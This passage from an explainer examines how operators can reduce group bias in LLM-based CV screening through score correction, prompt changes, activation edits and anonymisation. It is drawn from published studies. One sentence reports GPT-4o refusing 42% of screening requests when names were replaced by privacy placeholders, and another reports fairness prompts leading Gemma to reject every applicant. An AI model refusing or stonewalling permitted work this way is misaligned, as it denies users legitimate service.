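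Both studies fine-tuned their models, so neither quite matches the situation of an operator that only writes prompts. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, examined that case with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often a model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she". They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for every model. For other characteristics, in a different question-answering test, the correlation ranged from about 0.4 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

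This makes the provider's work look more important for hosted models than Steed and colleagues' results suggest, because a prompt doesn't overwrite what the model has learned the way thousands of training examples can. However, a correlation shows that the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same, but doesn't measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers switched to a simple prompt. The study also made no claim about causes.

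### What providers measure

Providers do test their models for bias, but mostly for other kinds. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers political even-handedness, a stereotype benchmark and election integrity. The political test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing ideological positions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on it, up from 94.9% for its predecessor.

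Political bias has been a prominent concern for some time. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described political even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. It linked the industry's attention to political bias to the Trump administration's procurement rules. A model that treats both parties' arguments equally can still rate one group's CVs lower than another's.

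The bias section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists a single evaluation, of "first-person fairness", which also appears in the GPT-5.5 card. First-person fairness concerns how a chatbot treats its user, for instance whether it gives different answers to people with typically male and female names. The user of a CV screener is the recruiter, so OpenAI's evaluation doesn't cover how the model treats applicants.

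The stereotype benchmark comes closest to what an employer would want to know. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and asks which of them was forgetful. In the ambiguous version nothing in the text settles the matter, and the correct answer is "unknown". In the disambiguated version, an extra sentence gives the answer. The bias score shows whether errors lean towards stereotypes (positive) or away from them (negative). Anthropic reports these results:

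| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | 72.4% | 1.77% |

The models answer ambiguous questions almost perfectly, but when the text contains the answer, they get between 10% and 28% wrong. Anthropic attributes the negative scores to a slight tendency to answer "cannot be determined" more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. So the models seem to have learned to avoid judging people when a stereotype is involved, sometimes even when the facts are clear.

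A CV screener can't answer "unknown". It has to rate every applicant, usually on incomplete evidence, so its task is closest to the ambiguous questions with that answer removed. A model could score 100% on the ambiguous questions by answering "unknown" and still rate group A slightly higher when it has to choose. A difference of a few points, repeated over 1,500 applications, would be enough to produce selection rates of 30% and 21%.

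### Whether stereotype scores predict decisions

The research gives little reason to treat a good benchmark score as evidence of fair decisions in a particular task. Before any intervention, Steed and colleagues found that bias in the original model correlated with bias in the fine-tuned model at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms in the toxicity task. The original bias could therefore account for about 18% and 35% of the variation, respectively. Most of that link disappeared once they took the fine-tuning data into account.

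Sivakumar and colleagues attribute some of the weak correlations in earlier research to the use of unrelated measures for the original model and the task. Their own correlations are high partly because they used the same measure and the same sentences for both. An operator, by contrast, has a provider's score on questions about book clubs and wants to predict decisions about CVs.

Even with identical test sentences, a buyer who compares models' bias scores before prompting could choose the one that is more biased once prompted. On sentences with only one possible reading, Llama 3 8B showed more bias than Falcon 40B before prompting (28% against 19%), but less with a simple prompt (7% against 11%).

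## The case for correcting scores after the model has answered

The best-known method of score correction comes from Hardt and colleagues. It sets a separate cutoff for each group, based on how past applicants with each score turned out. Its defenders make a strong claim: when the scores are good, training with a fairness constraint can't do noticeably better. (A later section asks whether operators can get well-calibrated scores and group data, and whether the law allows different cutoffs for different groups.)

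### Finding the cutoffs

The calculation requires only the number of people in each group who had each score and each outcome in past cases, so whoever does it never has to see a CV.

Suppose the CV screener sorts applicants into three bands, and the employer knows how 200 people from each group turned out.

| Applicants | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would do the job well | 60 | 30 | 10 |
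| Group A, would do it badly | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Group B, would do the job well | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Group B, would do it badly | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the employer selects only the high band, the true positive rate is 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B. The false positive rate is 0.10 in both groups. The decisions are right for 75% of group A and 65% of group B.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which the employer could achieve by selecting 20 more good applicants from group B. It could look for them in the middle band, which has 30 good applicants and 40 bad ones. The screener gives all 70 the same score, so the employer can only choose among them at random. If it admits two thirds of the band, it can expect 20 good applicants and about 27 bad ones. The true positive rate in group B rises to 0.60, and accuracy there falls from 0.65 to about 0.617.

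The employer could also close the gap by rejecting a third of group A's high band. But that band has six good applicants for every bad one, so the employer would lose 20 good applicants and avoid only about three bad ones. Raising group B's rate would hurt the employer much less. The method compares the losses from every possible shared rate in this way, and in this example 0.60 is best.

The lottery results from the coarse score. Hardt and colleagues show that when scores are continuous, so that almost nobody ties, equal opportunity needs only one fixed cutoff per group. If the screener could rank the 70 people in group B's middle band, the employer would take those ranked highest, and if the ranking was any good, fewer of the people it took would do the job badly.

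The problem is worse when the screener returns only yes or no. Suppose it returns yes for the high band and no for everyone else. Group B's refusals now include 60 good applicants and 90 bad ones, with nothing to tell them apart. To accept 20 more good applicants, the employer has to reverse a third of the refusals at random, which also lets in 30 bad ones. Accuracy in group B falls to 0.60.

### The same applicants under other criteria

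Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which is much harder to achieve. Hardt and colleagues show why by plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. A group whose scores are more informative has a higher curve. An employer can also reach any point on the straight line between two points of a curve by choosing at random between their cutoffs, and so can reach the whole area underneath. Equalized odds requires a single point that every group can reach, so the best available point lies on whichever curve is lowest there.

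In the example, group B's curve is lower throughout. Its best point is the original one, with a true positive rate of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so group A's performance has to drop to match it. The employer would have to turn away 28 of the 70 people in group A's high band by lot and take eight of the 60 in its middle band, which would benefit nobody in group B.

| Rule | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Selected, A / B | Overall accuracy |
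|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 60% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 35% / 25% | 70.0% |
| Demographic parity | 60% / 49% | 10% / 21% | 35% / 35% | 69.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 60% / 60% | 10% / 37% | 35% / 48% | 68.3% |
| Equalized odds | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 65.0% |

The impact ratio is below the four-fifths threshold both before and after the correction for equal opportunity. It starts at 25 / 35 = 0.71, to group B's disadvantage, and ends at 35 / 48 = 0.72, to group A's disadvantage. The disadvantage switches groups because the employer has to admit many more people from group B to find the good applicants whom the screener failed to recognise. If the employer only wanted a ratio of 0.8, it could have admitted just six more people from group B.

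*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises proofs that the best rule with equal selection rates, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates across groups always uses a separate cutoff for each group. Some other criteria lead to strange results. If the employer wanted the same share of selected applicants in each group to turn out well, the best rule could sometimes select the lowest-scoring people in one group.

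### Why a good score is enough

The previous section mentioned a theorem that correcting the best possible score gives the best possible fair decisions. The proof starts with any fair rule that reads the whole CV, perhaps one produced by fairness-constrained training. A new rule replaces each applicant's CV with that of a random person who has the same score and belongs to the same group, then applies the original rule to the substitute. If the score is the best possible estimate of the applicant's chances, the two people are equally likely to do the job well, and nothing else in their CVs helps predict whether they will. The new rule therefore makes as many errors as the original and has the same true and false positive rates in each group. But it uses only the score and the group, so a correction could have produced it.

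Real scores are never the best possible, so Hardt and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Take the people in one group with one outcome, such as the good applicants in group B, and compare the share who score above some cutoff with the share who would do so under the best possible score. Let d be the largest such difference for any group, outcome and cutoff. Then, for equalized odds and equal opportunity alike,

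error of the corrected rule ≤ error of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

If the two scores never differ by more than one percentage point in this sense, correction adds at most about three errors per hundred decisions. At five points, the bound is 14, which is too weak to be of much use.

Nobody can calculate d for a real screener, because nobody has the best possible score to compare it with, so the theorem can't certify a particular model. It does explain the counterexample of Woodworth and colleagues, where the model's output leaves out the work test and is therefore far from the best possible score. The bound is also relative to the best fair rule, which will itself be poor if the CVs contain little evidence of who would do the job well. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their correction only when an organisation can no longer improve its data. The employer could improve its data without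 access to the weights, for example by adding the result of a work test to what the screener reads.

### What the criteria cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cutoff for everyone, the lender earns 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black people who would repay have a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would. The lender earns 92.8% with separate cutoffs that satisfy equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit that much because the lender has to treat every group's scores as if they were as uninformative as those of the group whose repayment is hardest to predict.

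Demographic parity caused the smallest loss of any correction in the hiring example, but it causes the largest here. Good applicants were equally common in both hiring groups, while default rates in the credit data differ by race. To equalise approval rates, the lender has to approve many people who will default or refuse many who would repay. An operator therefore can't tell in advance which criterion will cause the largest loss, but it can calculate the loss from each using the same totals it uses to set the cutoffs.

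The decision-maker pays much of this cost, and Hardt and colleagues consider that an advantage. When a lender uses a single cutoff and its scores work badly for a small group, good borrowers in that group go without loans, and the lender has little reason to care. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve more risky borrowers from that group to reach the good ones, so it can save money by learning to predict the group's behaviour better.

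### Eleven thousand models

After 2016, hundreds of papers proposed methods meant to improve on this correction. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many of the comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually made the correction eliminate the gap completely but let the rival method leave some of it. They also often applied the two methods to different models, so a rival could get better results simply because its underlying model predicted better.

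To deal with the first problem, they worked out how to correct a model to any chosen gap. Allowing a small gap can make a difference to applicants. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for any lottery.

For the second problem, they invented "unprocessing". Suppose a screener trained with a fairness penalty is 80% accurate and has a gap of two points, while an ordinary screener is 82% accurate and has a gap of nine, so neither is clearly better. Unprocessing the fair screener means choosing the cutoff on its scores for each group that makes the decisions as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary screener's, and correcting the ordinary screener to a gap of two points should work at least as well. If its accuracy rises to 83%, its scores are the better ones to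 correct.

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models for each of five prediction tasks based on US census data, such as predicting income or employment. The models covered 20 combinations of ordinary learning methods and fairness methods. They repeated this with two racial groups instead of four and added a medical dataset, for a total of 11,000 models. In each case they unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one, and corrected its scores to reach each level of gap between groups.

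That single corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the 95% margin of error. The correction usually took seconds, while one of the best rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

Fairness-aware training can still produce better scores. In three of the five census tasks (with four groups), the most accurate model came from a fairness method. In two of them, the method removed correlations with race from the data, and in the third, it trained the model under a fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may do well partly because they use more computing power. An organisation can use these methods and still set its cutoffs afterwards.

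An operator can follow the same procedure with the hosted models it can rent. It would test each model on past cases of its own, choose the most accurate one and correct that model's scores. This is also a better way to choose a model than using the provider's stereotype benchmarks.

The evidence doesn't yet reach that far, though. All six datasets were tables of facts such as age, education and occupation. The type of model that did best on every census task combines many small decision trees. Such models are very good at this kind of data and probably come close to the best possible score. Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images. In the Google experiment with toxic comments, a training penalty on embeddings worked somewhat better than a correction. The medical dataset was also much smaller than the others, and its margins of error were wide. Hardt helped develop the original method and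 co-wrote this defence of it, although the code and detailed results are public, so others can check them.

### Deciding without knowing the group

Separate cutoffs are group-aware, meaning that the operator must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. A group-blind method uses group labels only during setup, and the operator then makes decisions without them. Many employers would prefer a group-blind method because it doesn't openly apply a different standard to each group.

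Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, developed corrections of both kinds for any black-box model and studied how much accuracy group-blindness costs. For equal opportunity, the starting point is that each selected applicant contributes a certain amount to the gap in true positive rates:

chance of doing well × (chance of being in A / share of A − chance of being in B / share of B)

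The first term is the chance that someone with this CV would do the job well. The chances in brackets are the chances that a good applicant with this CV belongs to each group, and the shares are the proportions of all applicants who are in each group and would do well. The gap is the average of these contributions over all applicants, counting those who were not selected as zero. A group-blind rule can therefore reduce the gap by favouring applicants with negative contributions, in practice good applicants who seem likely to belong to group B.

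The loss of accuracy depends on how well the employer can guess an applicant's group from the CV. Suppose the employer in the example no longer knows anyone's group, but can guess it correctly 90% of the time within every band. It selects the high band as before, plus five sixths of the middle-band applicants it guesses are in group B. The true positive rate is then 62.5% in both groups, and overall accuracy is 68.1%, only slightly below the 68.3% of the group-aware correction.

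Now suppose the CVs contain no sign of group, so the employer has only the three bands to go on. Group A has 20 more good applicants than group B in the high band and 20 fewer in the low band. The true positive rates can be equal only if the employer selects the same proportion of the low band as of the high band. The best such rule selects everyone in both bands, and its accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. Hou and Zhang prove more generally that a group-blind rule may lose all useful accuracy under a strict fairness requirement.

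A group-blind correction works best when the model can predict who belongs to which group, and then it is blind mostly in name. It also changes who benefits. Someone in group B whose CV gives no hint of it gets no help, while a few people in group A are selected because the employer mistook them for members of group B.

### Correcting a closed language model

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) applied this idea to language models whose weights are secret. Earlier theory had shown that the best group-blind rule depends on the probabilities of the outcome and the group, given the input. A language model can estimate both when prompted, so the researchers used the model only to produce these estimates and trained their own small classifier on them.

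For the CV screener, the procedure would go like this:

1. Ask the model whether the applicant would do the job well. Then ask which group the applicant belongs to, assuming that they would do well, and again assuming that they would do badly. Each question is multiple choice.
2. Record the log probabilities of the answer options, and combine them into four numbers, one for each pairing of group and outcome.
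3. Adjust these numbers to match past cases with known groups and outcomes, and train a small classifier on them with an ordinary fairness method.

The employer asks the model the same three questions about each new applicant, and the small classifier makes the decision. This takes three calls to the model per applicant instead of one, but the employer doesn't need a record of the applicant's group. If it has that record, the first question is enough.

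Correction can overlap with fairness-constrained training. Two of the three fairness methods that Xian and colleagues tried apply a constraint or penalty during training, but only to the small classifier. An operator can therefore use fairness-constrained training with a hosted model, as long as it can get the model's scores.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. They used five datasets, two on income and one each on reoffending, occupations in online biographies and toxic comments. They measured how much accuracy each method kept as the permitted gap shrank. The method worked on all five datasets and with all four models, and more capable models tended to do better.

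On the open-weight models, Xian and colleagues could also train the same fairness methods on embeddings, which contain thousands of numbers instead of a handful. The methods generally did better with fewer numbers, probably because the training sets had only 2,000 to 20,000 examples. A classifier with 4,096 inputs and 2,000 examples can easily learn accidental patterns.

They tested the effect of sample size on only one of the income datasets, with two Llama models. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, their method beat both the embeddings and the original table of facts. With more examples, its performance levelled off, and first the table and then the embeddings overtook it. The four scores are easy to learn from, but they leave out much of the information the model has processed. This is the previous section's objection to late correction, and its practical importance depends on how much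 data the operator has. An employer with a few hundred known outcomes loses little by working from scores alone, but a bank with 20,000 may lose a good deal.

Xian and colleagues also removed the questions about group and trained the classifier on the outcome predictions alone. The results were worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions were in the reoffending, biography and comment datasets, where leaving out the questions sometimes did no harm. In the reoffending data, the model's answers to these questions predicted race with only about 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so they added little. In the biographies, the predicted probabilities of 28 occupations already revealed the person's sex with 88% accuracy, so the questions had little to add.

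All of this depends on log probabilities. Without them, an operator can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. But *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found that stated confidence was significantly worse than scores from the model's output probabilities at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

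### Six corrections at a college

The least encouraging evidence comes from a setting much like that of an operator using a vendor's model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that predicts which new students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the rest. The college could not change the system, which came from a commercial platform. The researchers built a similar model from 168,550 student records, treated it as closed, and applied six published corrections. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities.

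Two of the six methods widened a gap between groups. The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Both methods required a setting for which group was disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group. International students were the smaller group, so one method gave them even more predictions of success and domestic students fewer, and the gap grew from 16 points to 21. When McConvey and colleagues set that method to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, the gap shrank to about nine points. With the same change, the other method left the predictions unchanged.

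A third method gave every group about the same rate of predicted success, but set that rate at 50%. It would therefore have flagged half of all students as needing help, or about 100 per adviser at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers.

These are real dangers for an operator that runs a correction without checking its assumptions. They apply less to the method of Hardt and colleagues, which was not among the six. The operator doesn't have to specify who is disadvantaged, because the method calculates each group's cutoff from the observed error rates. It also doesn't aim for an arbitrary selection rate.

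A correction would still need the right criterion, and the college example shows how easy it is to choose the wrong one. A struggling student who is predicted to succeed receives no help, even though the prediction sounds favourable. The model missed 56% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic students. By that measure, international students were worse off from the start, and the college should have flagged more of them. A correction for equal opportunity would not have accounted for this gap, because it compares only the students who went on to succeed.

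In the fourth example, a method had to bring true positive rates for gender groups within five percentage points of each other. It did so by predicting success for almost everyone, which raised the share of struggling women whom the model missed from 56% to 84%. Women and men were already within five points, at 97% and 93%. The group outside the limit was students of unknown gender, at 67%, who made up only 42 of the 42,138 students in the test. The method changed 4,842 predictions, apparently to satisfy the requirement for those 42.

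The 67% is 12 of the 18 students in that group who succeeded, so its standard error is about 11 points. Hou and Zhang partly address this problem. Most corrections guarantee fairness only as the number of cases grows without limit, whereas theirs works for the sample the operator has, keeping the gap on new cases below a chosen level with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But the guarantee reduces accuracy, and the reduction is larger for smaller samples. With 18 people, an operator would have to accept a wide gap or lose most of the model's predictive power.

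## The case for changing prompts, inputs and generated text

A small employer may lack the scores and past cases that score correction needs, but it can always change what it sends to the model. It can tell the model to ignore gender, show it examples of good decisions or delete the names from the CVs. The main attraction of this approach is that anyone can rewrite a prompt in minutes. An operator can also overturn the model's decisions, so *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) goes too far when it calls prompting the only way to intervene in a model behind an interface.

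The employer still has to find out whether the new prompt works. Most research on hiring uses a paired test, in which the model evaluates the same CV twice and only the name, or some other sign of the applicant's group, changes. This measures how that sign affects the model's output. A screener could pass the test perfectly and still select 30% of group A and 21% of group B, because the real CVs of the two groups differ in other ways.

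### Anti-bias instructions

Anti-bias instructions work well in simple paired tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by repeating two earlier experiments. They told models to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview each applicant, and tried four instructions, from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With these instructions, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

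Then they kept the anti-bias instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants over white applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when the details came from Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less.

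Karvonen and Marks couldn't predict when a gap would appear. With Meta's details, the gap vanished if the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity statements from Meta's careers page were causing the gap, but it stayed about the same when they removed those statements from the prompt. Their prompts also left out detailed job descriptions, and providers have since released newer models. An employer therefore can't infer its own gap from these figures and has to test the full prompt it uses.

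Instructions have also failed to reduce bias reliably in other tests. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to rate 60 Japanese CVs from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The researchers then told the models in Japanese to disregard the name and not to guess gender from it. The standardised effect shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but grew in Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers found no meaningful reduction overall. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a request to explain the reasoning nor a statement encouraging diversity consistently reduced the bias when added to the prompt.

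An instruction can also close the gap between groups in a useless way, by making the model reject every applicant. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that many fairness prompts had this effect on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. The employer should therefore check how many people the tool selects, as well as the difference between groups.

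### Changing the model's activations instead

Karvonen and Marks had more success working inside the model. As a language model processes a CV, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. They then rescaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction u that tracks race, and found a direction for gender in the same way.

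The edit moves the activations along each direction to a neutral midpoint. If v is the list of numbers and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u, the edited list is

v − (v · u − b) u

The term in brackets measures how far v lies from the midpoint toward either group, and the edit subtracts that amount. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every layer and to every word fragment while the model ran.

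They took the directions from artificial examples, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two versions of Gemma 3. Nguyen and Tan had tried related edits on race in Gemma. Replacing the race-related part of the activations with an average cut their measure of bias by 58%, and removing that part cut it by 81%. But according to Karvonen and Marks, those edits did not carry over well from one prompt template to another.

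Only whoever runs the model can make such edits, which for a hosted model means the provider. All four models that Karvonen and Marks edited had public weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the commercial models whose gaps they measured. An operator or vendor that runs an open-weight model can use the method and avoid most of the cost of retraining, since the edit needs only some averages and a small calculation in each layer. But the evidence comes from paired tests, so the edit may do little about a gap that results from differences between the groups' CVs.

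### Why a model cannot balance groups one applicant at a time

The employer might try to close its own gap by adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to select both groups at the same rate. But like a fine-tuning grader, the model judges one CV at a time and has no count of the people already selected. It can follow the instruction only by favouring group B in general, with no guidance on how much. Atwood and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak results of fairness prompts on toxic comments.

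In one test in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked a model to predict which people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and told it to give women and men the positive label with equal probability. The model still gave that label to 23% of the women and 35% of the men. Instructions to ignore sex, or to favour women slightly, also helped some models and not others.

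One answer is to show the model several people at once. The current version of *Few-Shot Fairness* describes one such method, FABLE, which puts 12 people in a prompt along with a definition of the fairness criterion, such as demographic parity. Because a model may favour people near the start or end of a list, FABLE repeats the request with the same 12 people in five different orders and takes a majority vote on each person. The researchers tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small, with data on income, reoffending and admission to law school.

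Stating a group criterion improved the fairness score in all 72 comparisons. It also reduced accuracy in all 72, from about 68% to 58% on average when the prompt contained no worked examples.

The score is the share of batches in which the two groups' selection rates are no more than 20 percentage points apart. With six people from each group, the numbers selected can differ by at most one. The average score rose from about 0.51 to 0.59 without worked examples, and from 0.53 to 0.61 with them. But tossing a coin for each person would meet this standard in about 61% of batches. Since accuracy also moved towards the 50% that a coin would achieve, some of the improvement may have come from more random decisions.

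The batches were also unrealistic. Each contained three people for every combination of group and true outcome, so a perfect model would have satisfied demographic parity automatically. An employer can't build such batches, because it doesn't know who would do the job well. In a real batch of 12, one group will often have the stronger applicants by chance, and forcing equal rates in every batch would reduce accuracy more than forcing them over the whole hiring round.

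Cherepanova and colleagues used batches of 40 and asked the model to revise its own decisions. It made its predictions, calculated the share of positive labels for each sex, and changed some borderline cases if the shares were more than 15 points apart. On the income data, the impact ratio for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 0.50 to 0.98, and accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. But on data about public health coverage, the ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Counting selections and changing borderline cases is a form of score correction, and ordinary software would count more reliably. The model helps by picking out the borderline cases when the operator has no scores.

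### Finding a prompt by trial and error

An operator can also adjust the prompt by measuring the selection rates that one version produces, changing the wording and measuring again. Cherepanova and colleagues automated this by having a language model write a new fairness instruction, showing it the resulting selection rates, and repeating the cycle 100 times.

They tried the same approach with worked examples. For each person, they searched the data for similar people of the same sex and added those cases to the prompt, labelled with the model's own earlier predictions. They tested 36 combinations of the share of positive examples for women and the share for men. Using more positive examples for women raised the share of women whom the model labelled positive, sometimes above the share of men. The examples therefore have much the same effect as lowering the cutoff for one group, and the operator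 has to know which group each person belongs to.

The table shows the impact ratio and accuracy on the income data.

| Model | Original prompt | Best instruction | Best mix of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78, 77% | 0.94, 77% | 0.94, 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36, 83% | 0.55, 81% | 0.93, 80% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51, 79% | 0.95, 78% | 0.91, 76% |

These results look as good as those from score correction, but the researchers chose the winning prompts partly by their impact ratios on the same test data that the table reports. With 100 instructions to choose from, some will do well by luck, so the ratios would probably be worse for new people. An employer that has received all its applications before it decides on any could legitimately choose a prompt this way, because demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes, but it would have to repeat the search in the next hiring round.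 A better impact ratio can also come with less equal error rates. For Llama 3 8B, the best instruction lowered the paper's equalized odds ratio, where 1 is perfect, from 0.90 to 0.79.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompt-based methods with eight classical ones, such as fairness-constrained training and score correction on small models. The data covered income, reoffending and credit card default. The prompt-based methods ran on GPT-4o mini with up to 16 examples in each prompt. On average, the classical methods left 48% smaller gaps in selection rates and 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. In repeats of the income tests with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the classical methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

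Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies were more positive because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome, as FABLE does. When Li and colleagues switched from a balanced test set to one with the natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

The classical methods had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of records, while each prompt contained at most 16. Cherepanova and colleagues tested a classical model trained with a fairness constraint on only 50 labelled examples. On the income data, it had an impact ratio of 0.57 and an accuracy of 76%, both worse than Llama 3 8B with its best instruction. A bank with thousands of past loans in a table therefore has little reason to make these decisions with a prompt, but an employer with only 50 known outcomes may have good reason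 to, especially as its CVs are text. Neither study tested data of that kind.

### Removing names and other clues

An operator can delete a name instead of telling the model to ignore it. In the Japanese study, this removed nearly all of the gender effect. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free program that finds personal details. It caught every name but replaced each one with a placeholder indicating a private person, and GPT-4o then refused to answer 42% of the time. A neutral label such as "Applicant 17" might avoid this. Either way, the vendor's software shouldn't treat a refusal as a low rating.

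Deleting the name works in a paired test because the name is the only difference between the two CVs, but real CVs contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one gender. The models they tested identified both ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference to how well Gemini 3 Flash recognised ethnicity, but when the researchers also deleted the languages, its score fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

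These clues affected decisions too. Across 18 models, CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, although the qualifications were identical. Asking for a short explanation before the decision widened the disparities in some models. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as volunteering at a mosque, so most real CVs would reveal less.

An employer could delete these details as well, but some of them, such as languages and education, are qualifications for many jobs. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, and the open-weight models favoured graduates of two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over those of Georgetown and Emory. Removing the college would hide this clue to a candidate's race, but also information that a recruiter might want.

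The favoured groups also differ between studies. Models favoured Black applicants and women in the American tests, women in the Japanese test, and Chinese and Caucasian men in Singapore. An employer that writes a prompt to offset an assumed bias against one group could widen the gap if the model already favours that group.

### Averaging the answers for both groups

Another option is to keep the clue and cancel its effect. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose getting two scores for each person, one for each value of the group, and using the average:

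fair score = ½ × (score as a member of A + score as a member of B)

If a model scores a CV 0.62 under a man's name and 0.54 under a woman's, the operator can use the average, 0.58, as the fair score whoever sent it. The operator doesn't need to know the applicant's group, and averaging moves no score by more than half the difference between the two, but it requires a second call to the model.

Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging produces demographic parity (here, equal average scores) if everything else about a person is statistically independent of their group. Job applicants almost never meet that condition. In their tests, on three datasets and three types of classical model, most of the gap usually remained. On the income data, the difference between men's and women's selection rates fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points with logistic regression, but only from 18.5 to 16.5 with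 XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Accuracy hardly changed. Averaging cancels only the direct effect of the field that records a person's sex, and other fields, such as marital status, still differ between men and women.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how far error rates can differ between groups after averaging, and proposes it as a certificate of fairness. The limit is half the average difference between the two scores, calculated separately for each outcome. This can't be right in general. If a model ignores the group field, the two scores are identical and the limit is zero, but the model can still make more errors for one group because of the other fields. An operator therefore can't rely on the limit to show that its tool satisfies equalized odds.

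Arévalo and Oliva didn't test language models. A CV has no single field for the group, so an employer would have to change the name and perhaps other details, and the altered CV might still list a women's football team under a man's name. The scores for the original and altered CVs must also be precise enough for their average to be meaningful. Averaging should reduce the effect of names alone about as much as deleting them, without the placeholder that led GPT-4o to refuse.

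### Measuring fairness in free text

The CV screener also writes a few lines about each applicant, and recruiters may rely on these more than on the rating. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare decisions, so they apply to this text only after someone converts it into yes-or-no answers. For example, the employer could record whether each summary recommends an interview or mentions a gap in employment, then compare the rates between groups.

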